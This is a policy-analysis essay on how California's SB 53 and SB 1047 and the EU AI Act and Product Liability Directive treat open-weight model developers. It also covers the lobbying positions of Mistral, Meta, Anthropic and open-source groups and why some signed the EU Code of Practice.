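The developer can still face a civil penalty under SB 53 if its own conduct violated the law. For example, if its framework promised to test the model with its refusals removed and it skipped those tests, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. The maximum had been $10 million before the September 2025 amendments, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a startup with $300 million in revenue would not face it even if it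 failed to report a critical incident.

SB 53 does not protect developers from other lawsuits. The California Legislature expressly preserved rights and duties under existing law, so the grid's owner could still sue for negligence. The developer's published framework might help the owner, because a developer that broke its own safety promises would struggle to argue that it had been careful.

### Compensation in the EU

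The AI Act lets the Commission fine developers but gives victims no claim for damages. Their best legal option may be the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier models fall under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software.

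The revised directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a model as a hobby is exempt. If a company then builds that model into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the model.

It is less clear how this applies to large open-weight developers. Supplying something for free can still be a commercial activity, and the directive's recitals treat software as commercial if it is supplied in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for more than security, compatibility or interoperability. DeepSeek also sells access to the models it gives away, so a court could see the free release as part of its business. Meta and Mistral might not qualify for the exclusion even if their releases were non-commercial, because their more restrictive licences may not count as free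 and open-source. There is also some doubt about whether weights alone are software, because they need other software to run and the directive does not cover mere information.

The exclusion might not matter much in the example of the electricity grid, because most of the $500 million would be outside the directive anyway. Only individuals can claim under the directive, for death, injury, damage to property that is not used only for business, and loss of data they do not use professionally. A family could claim for a refrigerator that a power surge destroyed, but the grid's owner could not claim for its equipment.

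The family would still have to show that the model was defective. The developer would argue that it released a safe model and the stranger made it dangerous. The family could answer that safeguards anyone can remove for $10,000 were defective from the start. The directive gives each argument some support. A manufacturer can escape liability if the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, but courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use. If the model was defective on release, the stranger's part in the attack does not reduce what the developer owes the family.

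The grid's owner would have to sue under national law, which generally requires proof that the developer was at fault and that this fault caused the damage. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such cases easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a link between a company's fault and what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. The revised Product Liability Directive has similar rules on evidence, but only for the claims it covers. Businesses harmed by an AI model therefore still depend on the law of each country.

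### Whether developers should answer for strangers

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who intended harm, not with a developer "who could not foresee, let alone block" every misuse. SB 1047's supporters replied that negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care. The April 2024 analysis for the California Legislature summarises the state's civil code as making people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property.

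The Chamber is right that developers have little power to block misuse after release, and all three laws largely reflect this. They do not require developers to disable other people's copies or guard weights that are already public. But developers fully control whether to publish. They can test the model, delay the release or keep the weights private, and SB 1047's duty of care applied to those decisions.

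The Chamber's argument about foreseeing misuse is weaker. A developer can predict that someone will remove its model's refusals, because people routinely do so, even if it cannot predict who will attack which power grid. Negligence law does not usually require a defendant to foresee the exact sequence of events, and a third party's crime does not always excuse a defendant whose carelessness made that kind of crime more likely.

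The supporters also overstated their case. Negligence law applies in principle, but a victim would first have to persuade a court that someone who publishes model weights owes a duty to strangers whom a criminal later harms, and in 2024 that question was unsettled. California also limits negligence claims for purely financial losses. In 2019 its Supreme Court rejected such claims from businesses that lost income because of a large gas leak near Los Angeles. Many businesses that closed during a blackout would probably face the same obstacle. SB 1047 would have created an explicit duty, allowed the Attorney General to enforce it and made waivers void. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* described this as providing "more clarity than existing tort law", but it would also have increased the legal risk for open-weight developers.

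This risk is harder for open-weight developers to pay for. A closed developer earns money from each use of its model and can raise prices to cover insurance or lawsuits. An open-weight developer earns nothing from most copies but remains liable for them, so it may decide not to publish a model that would do more good than harm. Without liability, however, a developer may publish a model that does more harm than good, because the harm falls on other people. The duty of care is meant to prevent both mistakes by making only careless developers pay. Its success depends on how well judges can recognise a careful release, and they would have had few precedents.

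### Tying duties to knowledge and control

A narrower rule would limit a developer's duties to what it knows and controls. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar rule for websites that host other people's content. A host is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. An open-weight developer would likewise have no duty to search for misuse of copies outside its control, but it would have to act if it learned, for example, that people were using its model to attack hospitals.

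This works fairly well for duties after release. The reporting deadlines in all three laws already depend on what the developer has learned or discovered. Once it knows of an attack, it can warn the authorities, stop offering the file, tell the companies that host the model and publish a safer version. It does not have to do anything about copies it cannot reach. Among the duties covered here, the main conflict is with the *Code of Practice* requirement that developers also look for incidents they do not yet know about.

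If liability for releasing a model depends on actual knowledge, developers have a reason not to test for dangerous capabilities. In the electricity grid example, a developer would be liable for publishing its model if it had tested the model and found that it could attack infrastructure, but not if it had never run the test. Negligence law avoids this by also considering what a reasonable developer should have known. Lawmakers could get a similar result by requiring tests before release and basing liability on the results, although developers would still have a reason to choose tests that are unlikely to reveal dangerous capabilities.

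A rule that bases liability on "control" must also specify when control is measured. If it is measured on the day of the attack, the developer would never be liable for a stranger's copy, because by then it controls nothing. On the day of release, the developer still controls everything about the model except what other people will do with it. Open-weight developers have good reason to prefer the first date, but that rule would end their responsibility when they publish the weights, the one step they cannot undo.

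## Positions on the EU AI Act

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version of the AI Act that exempted open-source components, except foundation models, which the final Act calls general-purpose models. Under that version, a volunteer group that published a language model would have had the same duties as OpenAI. Nonprofits, model-sharing sites and companies that favored open weights all objected, but they wanted different changes.

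### Drafting, 2023

*Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* is the fullest statement of the nonprofit case. EleutherAI, a research lab that began as a group of volunteers, published it in July 2023 with Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face, the dataset builder LAION and the think tank Open Future. The six organizations thought the Act could set a good precedent for the world, but they complained that Parliament had written Article 28b, the list of duties for foundation models, with large closed developers in mind.

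Their objections were practical. A quality management system requires a finished product and staff who know the law, which a typical volunteer project lacks. A duty to involve independent experts might mean paying outside auditors. Developers had to record energy use, which only the owner of the computing cluster can measure. Someone also had to keep the documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI had worked for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

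The coalition proposed two tiers of requirements. Every foundation model on the market would have to meet baseline requirements on risk assessment, data governance, technical documentation and transparency. The rest of Article 28b would apply only to models that developers deployed commercially or that passed a threshold, which a new AI Office would set and review.

| Coalition's request | Final Act |
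|---|---|
| Define "AI components" | Done, in a recital |
| Sharing open components in a public repository should not trigger the Act | Partly: it does not by itself count as monetisation, but a free download can still place a model on the market |
| An AI Office that works with open-source developers | An AI Office inside the Commission |
| Let researchers do limited testing in real-world conditions | Refused |
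| Heavier duties only for commercial models or above a threshold | Largely granted, through the systemic-risk tier |

On the last request, the coalition got more than it asked for. The baseline it proposed would have required every developer of an open model to assess risks and write technical documentation, but the final Act requires neither for open-source models below the systemic-risk tier.

The second request also served the business interests of two signatories. GitHub and Hugging Face run public repositories, and people might have stopped uploading models if doing so made them providers of a regulated product. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* emphasises the needs of individual developers and non-profit researchers. That argument isn't a pretext, because those developers and researchers did stand to lose.

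In one of the coalition's best examples, a reporter investigating why the photo app Lensa produced sexualised images of women traced the problem to specific pictures in the training data. The reporter could do this because LAION had published the dataset. But a developer can qualify for the Act's final exemption while withholding the data that such an investigation needs.

Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, wanted duties to depend on how a model is used. In *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models*, it proposed limiting Article 28b to models deployed in high-risk systems or intended for them. Other models on the market would follow only general principles such as transparency and fairness. Sharing a model for free outside a commercial activity would not count as putting it on the market.

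The company presented these amendments as help for "everyday developers" and independent researchers. They would also have helped Stability AI, because even a commercial release of an image generator would have been exempt from Article 28b unless its developer intended it for a high-risk system.

EU negotiators did not make a model's use the test for whether to regulate it, but the outcome on the definition of a regulated model was closer to what Stability AI wanted. The company had complained that Parliament's wording covered weather models and tools that classify content. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model trained specifically on weather patterns as outside the general-purpose rules, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face's community blog.

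### Mistral's campaign against rules for models

Mistral opposed any regulation of models. In October 2023 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared models to programming languages, which people can use to write malware as well as useful software. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reports that he concluded the firms building applications should make them safe. A month later, Mensch wrote that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduces.

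Accepting this argument would have exempted GPT-4 as well as Mistral's downloadable models. The argument is unrelated to openness, and no licence exemption could have addressed it.

Mistral had unusual access for a company founded in April 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, says Mistral's representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department a little over two months later. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, was previously France's secretary of state for digital affairs. He called for more regulation while in office in 2022, but in 2023 he helped start the *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, in which about 150 European companies objected to regulating foundation models heavily regardless of how they are used. Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, made a similar case in Berlin and had 12 meetings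 with ministers and state secretaries between June and November.

In November, France and Germany asked negotiators to drop the planned approach to foundation models, saying it would hurt companies such as Mistral. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting early, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper on 18 November calling for a code of conduct instead of rules in the Act.

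The December compromise kept binding rules but dropped most of Parliament's list and reserved the heavier duties for systemic-risk models.

Corporate Europe Observatory thinks lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha was decisive. That may be true of the lighter rules, although Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also lobbied, and governments that wanted national AI champions had their own reasons to support such rules. The claim is less convincing for the open-source exemption, because Mistral's public argument did not call for one, while Parliament's recitals already favoured open-source components and the coalition had asked negotiators to build on them.

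Mensch later told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". The compromise had made the rules easier to follow, but it had not met his objection in principle, because the law still regulated the models themselves. Mistral had no model trained with more than 10^25 operations when negotiators reached the deal, but it released one, Mistral Large 2, seven months later.

In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. The two had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied for looser rules, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. The negotiations gave Mistral another interest in light rules for large models, and they are hard to reconcile with the appeals to European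 sovereignty. They do not show that Microsoft directed the campaign, and Mistral had enough reason of its own to lobby.

### The guidelines and the Code, 2025

After the Act became law, open-source groups turned to its details. In an April 2025 post for Linux Foundation Europe, Osborne warned that the exemptions were "not blank cheques". The post's three calls to action were addressed to the open-source community, not lawmakers: learn about the Act, write guidance on it and build tools for testing models.

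Open-source advocates won a change in the third draft of the Code of Practice, from March 2025, which no longer required developers to have an acceptable-use policy and let them write "none exists" in the documentation form. Standard open licences let people use a model for any purpose, so a mandatory policy would have conflicted with them. The change matters most for open models in the systemic-risk tier, because developers of smaller open-source models don't have to produce that documentation.

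The August 2025 guide on Hugging Face's blog called the Act's treatment of researchers and open-source developers "good news". It listed OLMo 2, a model released with its training data and code, as partly exempt and Meta's Llama 3-8B as not exempt because of its licence. It also suggested that developers of very large models built mainly for research could avoid the systemic-risk tier by showing the Commission that their models' dangerous capabilities fall below those of models outside it. This asks for less than the 2023 paper did, and the Act already allows it.

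European companies were asking for a bigger change, a two-year pause on both the rules for high-risk systems and the duties on general-purpose models. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group, made the request in an open letter in early July 2025. Mensch signed it, as did Robin Rombach of Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models. The signatories complained that the duties on general-purpose models were due to begin within weeks, on 2 August, and the Code had not yet been published.

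The Commission refused to pause the Act's implementation. Its spokesperson said on 4 July that "there is no stop the clock", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The Code came out on 10 July, and Mistral had signed it by 18 July, when Meta announced that it would not sign, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*. Black Forest Labs also signed.

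Mistral's signing of the Code is consistent with the letter's stated reasons. The signatories had asked for clear and predictable rules, and the missing Code had since been published. But Mistral may have wanted a delay, failed to get it and chosen the easiest way to comply.

*Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, gave two reasons for the company's refusal: the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers, and it contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Neither reason is specific to open weights. Kaplan also endorsed the European companies' concerns and said the overreach would hold back frontier AI in Europe.

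The second reason has some merit. Free access for outside evaluators, fixed reporting deadlines and the commitment not to release a model at unacceptable risk all come from the Code, not Article 55. The Code's defenders can reply that a code of practice is supposed to turn broad duties into specific steps, and that a company may comply in another way.

Still, objections to the safety measures cannot fully explain Meta's refusal to sign the Code. A company can sign the Code's three chapters separately, and xAI signed only the one on safety and security. Meta could have left that chapter out and signed the one on transparency, which mostly provides a form for documentation that the Act already requires of Meta.

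### Why Mistral signed and Meta refused

The open-source exemption does little to explain why Mistral signed the Code of Practice and Meta did not. By July 2025, each company had published a model trained with more than 10^25 operations and attached commercial restrictions to it, so neither model could qualify. Mistral could skip the documentation for its smaller models under Apache 2.0, while the Llama models carried Meta's own licence, so if anything Mistral had less need of the Code.

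Home governments explain Mistral's decision to sign the code of practice better than Meta's refusal. France had championed Mistral in 2023 and had proposed a code of conduct, though as a replacement for binding rules, so a refusal by Mistral would have been embarrassing. But other American companies signed. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Several of them also publish open-weight models, so doing so did not in general prevent a company from signing.

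Meta also has more disputes with the EU than Mistral does. In an earlier open letter, it joined Ericsson and Spotify in criticising "inconsistent regulatory decision making" on AI. The letter focused on open-source models and multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* notes that both were priorities for Meta. In July 2026, a year after the refusal, the Commission preliminarily found that the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook breached the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of global turnover. A company in several disputes with the same regulator might not want to volunteer further commitments, but Google signed despite having fought the Commission for years.

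The list of signatories fits better with what the companies sell. Mistral sells AI to European businesses and public bodies, which have their own legal duties and can take reassurance from a supplier's signature. The large American signatories also sell AI to businesses. Meta, which did not sign, gave its models away in 2025 and earned its money from advertising. Nvidia did not sign either. It published a model above the EU threshold in 2024 but mainly sells chips. This is an inference from commercial interests, since neither Mistral nor Meta gave it as a reason.

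The size of possible fines may have mattered as well. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €200 million in turnover, the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover. A mistake could cost a smaller firm a larger share of its turnover, and the firm has less money for lawyers who could help it avoid one, so a ready-made way to comply is worth more to it.

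On 28 July 2026, Meta announced that it was joining a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, days before the corresponding duties took effect. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) rightly calls this a narrower reversal than it looks, because the labelling code covers what AI systems produce, not how developers build and test models. Meta also warned against more regulatory complexity in its announcement. Mistral signed the labelling code too, according to MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026).

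As of September 2026, Meta was still not listed as a signatory to the general-purpose Code. It has since begun offering its Muse Wonder models through an API, which gives it more business customers to reassure. If it still hasn't signed in another year or two, the commercial explanation for its not signing will look weaker.

### Chinese developers

Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed the Code, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Moonshot and Z.ai are also absent from the Commission's list of signatories. Not signing is weaker evidence of opposition than Meta's public refusal, and the Code offers little to some of these companies.

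DeepSeek-V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7, for example, probably qualify for the open-source exemption. Their developers do not need the Code of Practice's transparency chapter, because the exemption removes the documentation requirements that chapter covers. The safety chapter is for models in the systemic-risk tier, and neither model's training compute meets the threshold for that tier. The copyright chapter is therefore the only one still relevant to these models.

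This explanation doesn't fit Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was probably trained with more than 10^25 operations and has a licence that probably disqualifies it from the open-source exemption. If so, Moonshot has the full set of duties and would benefit from a recognised way to meet them. It may have decided that a voluntary promise to a foreign regulator was riskier than staying silent, but that is speculation.

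### Delay, simplification and enforcement

The companies that had asked for a pause got a partial one in 2026. The EU's simplification package postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The package did not delay the duties on general-purpose models or their enforcement. Airbus, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, which also signed the letter, may therefore benefit more than Mistral as a model developer.

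By then Mistral's demands had changed. In a white paper on European AI policy, Mistral asks the EU to clarify documentation duties and define the systemic-risk thresholds for general-purpose models. It wants new rules to wait until the relevant standards and guidelines exist, and it wants developers of general-purpose models to have access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under official supervision. With these proposals, Mistral accepts that the EU will regulate models, an approach Mensch had rejected in 2023.

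In its white paper's proposals on digital regulation, Mistral does not ask for a wider open-source exemption, even though it publishes the weights of its flagship model. Most of its proposals would help closed developers equally. Its request on thresholds is harder to interpret because the Act already contains a threshold. Mistral names no figure, but if the threshold were raised to 10^26 FLOP, the presumption of systemic risk would no longer apply to Mistral Large 2.

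Under the exemption, open-source developers still need a copyright policy, and publishing weights doesn't protect them from copyright claims over their training data. In 2026 Mensch also suggested that AI developers pay a levy in return for protection from liability for training on material accessible on the web, Columbia Gorge News reports. According to the article, an investigation had accused Mistral the month before of training on copyrighted books, including *Harry Potter*. The levy would give legal certainty to any developer that could afford it, but a volunteer group might find it harder to meet than the current duties.

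The Commission's new enforcement powers let it demand information and obtain access to models for evaluation. The Commission says it has also opened a confidential channel through which companies that build on a general-purpose model can report the model's developer. This could bring licence disputes to its attention. For example, a company could complain if it asked for documentation for a model with a restrictive licence and was told that the model was exempt because it was "open source".

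### Whether the exemption won anyone over

None of these groups clearly moved from opposition to support because of the exemption. The 2023 coalition had supported the Act from the start, on certain conditions. After the Act met most of those conditions, people from the same circles began writing compliance guides. Their remaining requests were about how to apply the rules, probably in part because of the exemption.

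The French open-source consultancy inno3 was less satisfied. It regards the separate exclusion for open-source AI systems as mostly a political statement, and says lawmakers designed the relief for general-purpose models in haste, borrowing concepts from software licences. It wants a stricter definition of openness and names Llama and Mistral 7B-Instruct as examples of open-washing. Mistral 7B-Instruct is a poor example, because Mistral released it under Apache 2.0.

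Mistral went from rejecting rules for models to tolerating them. Bertuzzi (2025) reports that in March 2025 Mensch still thought the Act had been premature and too focused on technology, but called it "in a workable state" and saw market fragmentation as a bigger problem. The open-source exemption probably did not cause this shift, because it does not cover Mistral's largest models and Mensch had already called the Act manageable before the Commission explained which licences would qualify. The removal of most of the duties Parliament had proposed is a better explanation. Even then, he maintained that the Act should not force him to disclose business secrets.

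The exemption may have influenced Meta's choice of licence for one model without changing the company's political position. Meta kept its restrictive Llama terms and opposed the Code, but it released Glimmer under Apache 2.0 in the month the Commission's powers took effect. If Glimmer is large enough to count as a general-purpose model and Meta has published the required information, the exemption probably covers it. Meta may have chosen the licence for other reasons, such as competing with Chinese models on the same terms. It returned to its own licence terms for the larger Muse Spark Open.

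## Positions on SB 1047

Lawmakers amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Several critics wrote both before and after lawmakers changed the provisions those critics disliked, so comparing objections with the responses to them is easier than in Europe. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had asked for objections, and in May he told developers in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024) that more than three months remained for amendments.

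### Who objected

The California Chamber of Commerce raised open source early, in an April letter to legislators. CalChamber (2024) complained that developers would have to build in a full shutdown capability and might be liable for downstream uses they could not control. The AI Alliance followed in May. IBM and Meta had launched the Alliance with more than 50 other members, including Hugging Face and Stability AI, and IBM made its public case against the bill mainly through the group. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports the Alliance's main argument, that a company has little or no control over a model once someone else has downloaded it.

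In June more than 140 startups signed a letter led by Y Combinator, according to From the New World, a newsletter that campaigned against the bill. The startups warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, and that the shutdown and testing rules could amount to a ban on open-source AI. In a letter from the same month, which the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) published, a coalition predicted "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier".

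Meta sent Wiener a five-page letter in June. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that the letter's two main complaints were that the bill would make developers meet standards nobody had written yet and that it put "unrealistic obligations" on companies that release open models. Rob Sherman, the Meta vice president who signed the letter, argued that nobody had yet developed benchmarks for the kind of safety testing the bill required.

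Several well-known researchers also opposed the bill. Wikipedia's article on the bill reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested it would kill open-source models. According to Understanding AI, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who also runs a fund that starts AI companies, said at the July event at Y Combinator that he would struggle to know how to comply. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune on 6 August that the bill was "well-meaning" but that its penalties and its restrictions on open-source development would harm innovation nationwide. Andreessen Horowitz was an investor in her startup, World Labs. These connections do not make the arguments wrong, but the critics were less independent of one another than the number of letters suggests.

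Wiener received the two most detailed letters in August. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent 14 pages on the 2nd, and Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) sent a joint letter on the 8th. Mozilla has long campaigned for open-source software. The joint letter compared an open model to a word processor, whose developer cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

After Wiener announced his last large set of amendments on 15 August, Anthropic, which had withheld its support in July, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) thanked Wiener for "many of the positive changes" but asked Newsom to pursue alternatives. On 23 August, business groups told legislators in CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. R Street Institute's *Coalition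 Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), a coalition letter of 27 August, acknowledged good-faith amendments but still asked for a veto. The AI Alliance said its concerns from May remained.

### What lawmakers changed

| Objection | Who raised it in 2024 | What lawmakers changed | What objectors said afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot shut down other people's copies | CalChamber, April; Y Combinator, June; Andreessen Horowitz, August | June: excluded derivatives outside the developer's control. August: limited the duty to covered models the developer controls | CalChamber still objected to a "kill switch" |
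| Developers are responsible for derivatives | AI Alliance, May; Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, August | August: required reasonable care instead of reasonable assurance, and limited critical harm to harm the developer caused or materially enabled | AI Alliance: concerns "remain". CalChamber: liability still "untenable" |
| No fine-tuning threshold, and later no minimum cost | Critics of the spring versions; Andreessen Horowitz, August, on cost | June: added a compute threshold. August: added a $10 million minimum | Mozilla welcomed positive changes without naming this one |
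| Penalties before any harm | Anthropic, July | August: limited penalties to harm or imminent threats, but kept court orders | Anthropic: much narrower, but court orders could still go too far |
| Criminal penalties for false certifications | Y Combinator, June; Andreessen Horowitz, August | August: removed the penalty of perjury | CalChamber acknowledged the change and stayed opposed |
| Too many models covered, now or later | Y Combinator, June; Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, August | June: added a $100 million minimum. August: gave an existing agency the power to change the compute threshold | Mozilla still objected to the power to change thresholds |
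| No accepted safety tests exist | Meta, June | August: let developers specify tests before release, not before training | Meta declined to discuss the amendments |
| The bill regulates models, not uses | CalChamber and R Street Institute, August | Nothing | Both had already seen the amendments |

Some of the changes fixed real faults in the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* counts the missing fine-tuning threshold as one such fault. The definition of a covered model was another. According to Understanding AI, the Senate's version included any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As training became more efficient, that wording would have covered ever smaller and cheaper models, many of them probably open-weight. Wiener dropped it when the bill reached the Assembly.

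Lawmakers also amended the bill in response to incorrect claims, which according to Brookings included the common ones about perjury and the "kill switch". Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, pointed out that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest but mistaken prediction about a model would not be a crime. He also said he had never intended the shutdown duty to cover copies outside a developer's control, and that the June amendments had made this "crystal clear".

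Andreessen Horowitz showed that the June text was less clear than that, because it applied the limit to derivatives but not to covered models themselves. The gap was real, though it probably posed little practical risk to open-weight developers, and lawmakers closed it in August.

Other parts of the firm's letter misread the bill. The letter claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, but the duties fell on developers. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the June definition, a person who modified a model became a developer only by fine-tuning it with enough compute. The firm also cited three existing models above 3×10^25 operations as evidence that the bill would soon cover startups. That figure applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, and a new model had to pass 10^26 operations to be covered.

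The historical comparison in Andreessen Horowitz's letter fails for a similar reason. In the 1990s the US restricted exports of "supercomputers" under limits that today's smartphones would exceed, and the firm expected SB 1047's compute threshold to become outdated in the same way. But the bill also had a cost threshold of $100 million, so it would not have covered cheaper training runs, however much compute they used. The firm replied that many AI startups, including some it had funded, had raised more than $100 million to train models. But those sums funded whole companies, while the threshold applied to the cost of computing for a single model.

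Wiener also made a mistake in his own letter when he wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred. In July 2024 the bill still allowed civil penalties without any harm, and Anthropic objected to this three weeks later. The August amendments made his description more accurate, although the Attorney General could still have asked for a court order before any harm.

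### Why Anthropic softened and Meta did not

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) promised the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if lawmakers made all of its proposed amendments, and said it "may or may not" do so if they made only some. It wanted companies to write and publish their own safety plans, and the state to punish dishonesty about a plan but not dictate its contents. If a catastrophe followed, a court would consider the plan's quality when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

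In August lawmakers abolished the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and removed the perjury penalty and a rule requiring uniform prices for computing and model access. They also made the quality of a developer's safety plan a factor in judging whether it had taken reasonable care. They rejected Anthropic's requests to drop identity checks on large cloud customers and to extend the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days. Anthropic had also proposed a fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Lawmakers adopted the $10 million figure but kept their compute threshold instead of the percentage. The sponsors presented the fine-tuning change as a protection for open source, although Anthropic, a closed developer, had asked for something similar three weeks before.

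On 21 August Anthropic described the new text as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but said it was not certain. This was a change of position but not quite an endorsement. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, it criticised SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates".

The August amendments came as a package, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one of them. But judging by Anthropic's two letters, two of the changes probably eased its concerns. In its July letter, Anthropic named enforcement before harm and the new regulator as its central concerns. Lawmakers then narrowed pre-harm enforcement and dropped the regulator from the bill, and in August Anthropic wrote that its concerns about innovation had been "greatly reduced".

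Meta's position is harder to test. In early August Kevin McKinley, its state policy manager, said that Meta agreed with the goals of Wiener's bill but worried about its effect on innovation, "particularly on open source innovation". He also called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", which suggests that Meta, unlike Anthropic, was not offering a list of edits. *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports both remarks and notes that Meta declined to discuss the amendments a week later.

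One explanation is that the amendments did much more for Anthropic than for Meta. The open-weight side's main complaint was downstream liability, which Anthropic wanted to keep. In its July letter, Anthropic argued that a laptop manufacturer should not be liable for a terrorist's use of a laptop, because the manufacturer cannot realistically prevent it. It argued that AI developers, however, can train their systems to refuse to help with destructive acts, and therefore have a duty to investigate and prevent such uses.

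This argument is much stronger for closed models than for open ones. Anthropic can train Claude to refuse, watch for attempts to get around the refusals, and ban the people responsible. Meta can also train a Llama model to refuse, but anyone who downloads it can remove that training cheaply. After release, Meta resembles the laptop manufacturer more than Anthropic does. The comparison isn't perfect, since Meta can test the model without its refusals before deciding whether to publish it.

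The bill would also have affected Meta soon. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the compute used to train AI models grows 4.1-fold each year. If Meta had followed that trend after Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model would have passed the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations in about eight months.

Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, similarly told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments appeased "a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for universities and open-source communities. His criticism is fair on liability for derivatives but too harsh overall. The $10 million minimum protected nearly everyone who fine-tunes open models, and the change to reasonable care helped any developer whose models strangers could modify.

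Compliance would also have required less change from Anthropic than from Meta. Anthropic had published a safety policy in 2023 and had already applied it to two major product launches. Meta did not publish a comparable framework until February 2025. The bill would largely have written Anthropic's existing practice into law and required competitors to follow it. Anthropic also stood to gain if liability discouraged Meta from giving away a model that competed with Claude. Neither letter mentions this incentive, but public letters include only the arguments a company is willing to make.

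Openness cannot be the whole explanation for Meta's opposition, because OpenAI and Google also opposed the bill and kept their best models closed. The Verge's *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill* reports that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead. Meta may have shared that preference and used open source as its most sympathetic argument. It may also have had a real problem with the bill's rules on derivatives that no amendment had solved. Its public statements fit both explanations. If Meta had said which change to those rules would satisfy it, and lawmakers had made that change, its response would have been much better evidence of its motives.

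### Objections that survived the amendments

The *Floor Alert* of 23 August argued that the bill still held developers liable for harm from any model built on theirs, "regardless of the acts of intervening third parties". Its example was someone fine-tuning a model on chemical or biological weapons data that the original developer had never used. It compared this to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around the engine.

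By then the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and as Calvin had explained for one of the sponsors, it excluded harm that the developer's model had not materially enabled. The *Floor Alert* itself asks, a few paragraphs later, whether releasing a model with some remaining risk could ever meet the reasonable care standard. It almost certainly could, because negligence law does not require people to eliminate every risk. But the business groups were right that the bill did not say how much remaining risk was acceptable.

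This objection is therefore stronger when it rests on legal uncertainty. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had asked lawmakers to define "reasonable assurance", which the bill explained only as something short of certainty. In August, lawmakers replaced it with a standard that courts have applied for generations, though not to published model weights. Understanding AI argued that a cautious company lawyer would advise against publishing a large model if any plausible reading of the law could cost millions. It also questioned whether a developer could defend a release by citing the model's benefits, such as helping people find and fix security holes. The August amendments did not settle that question.

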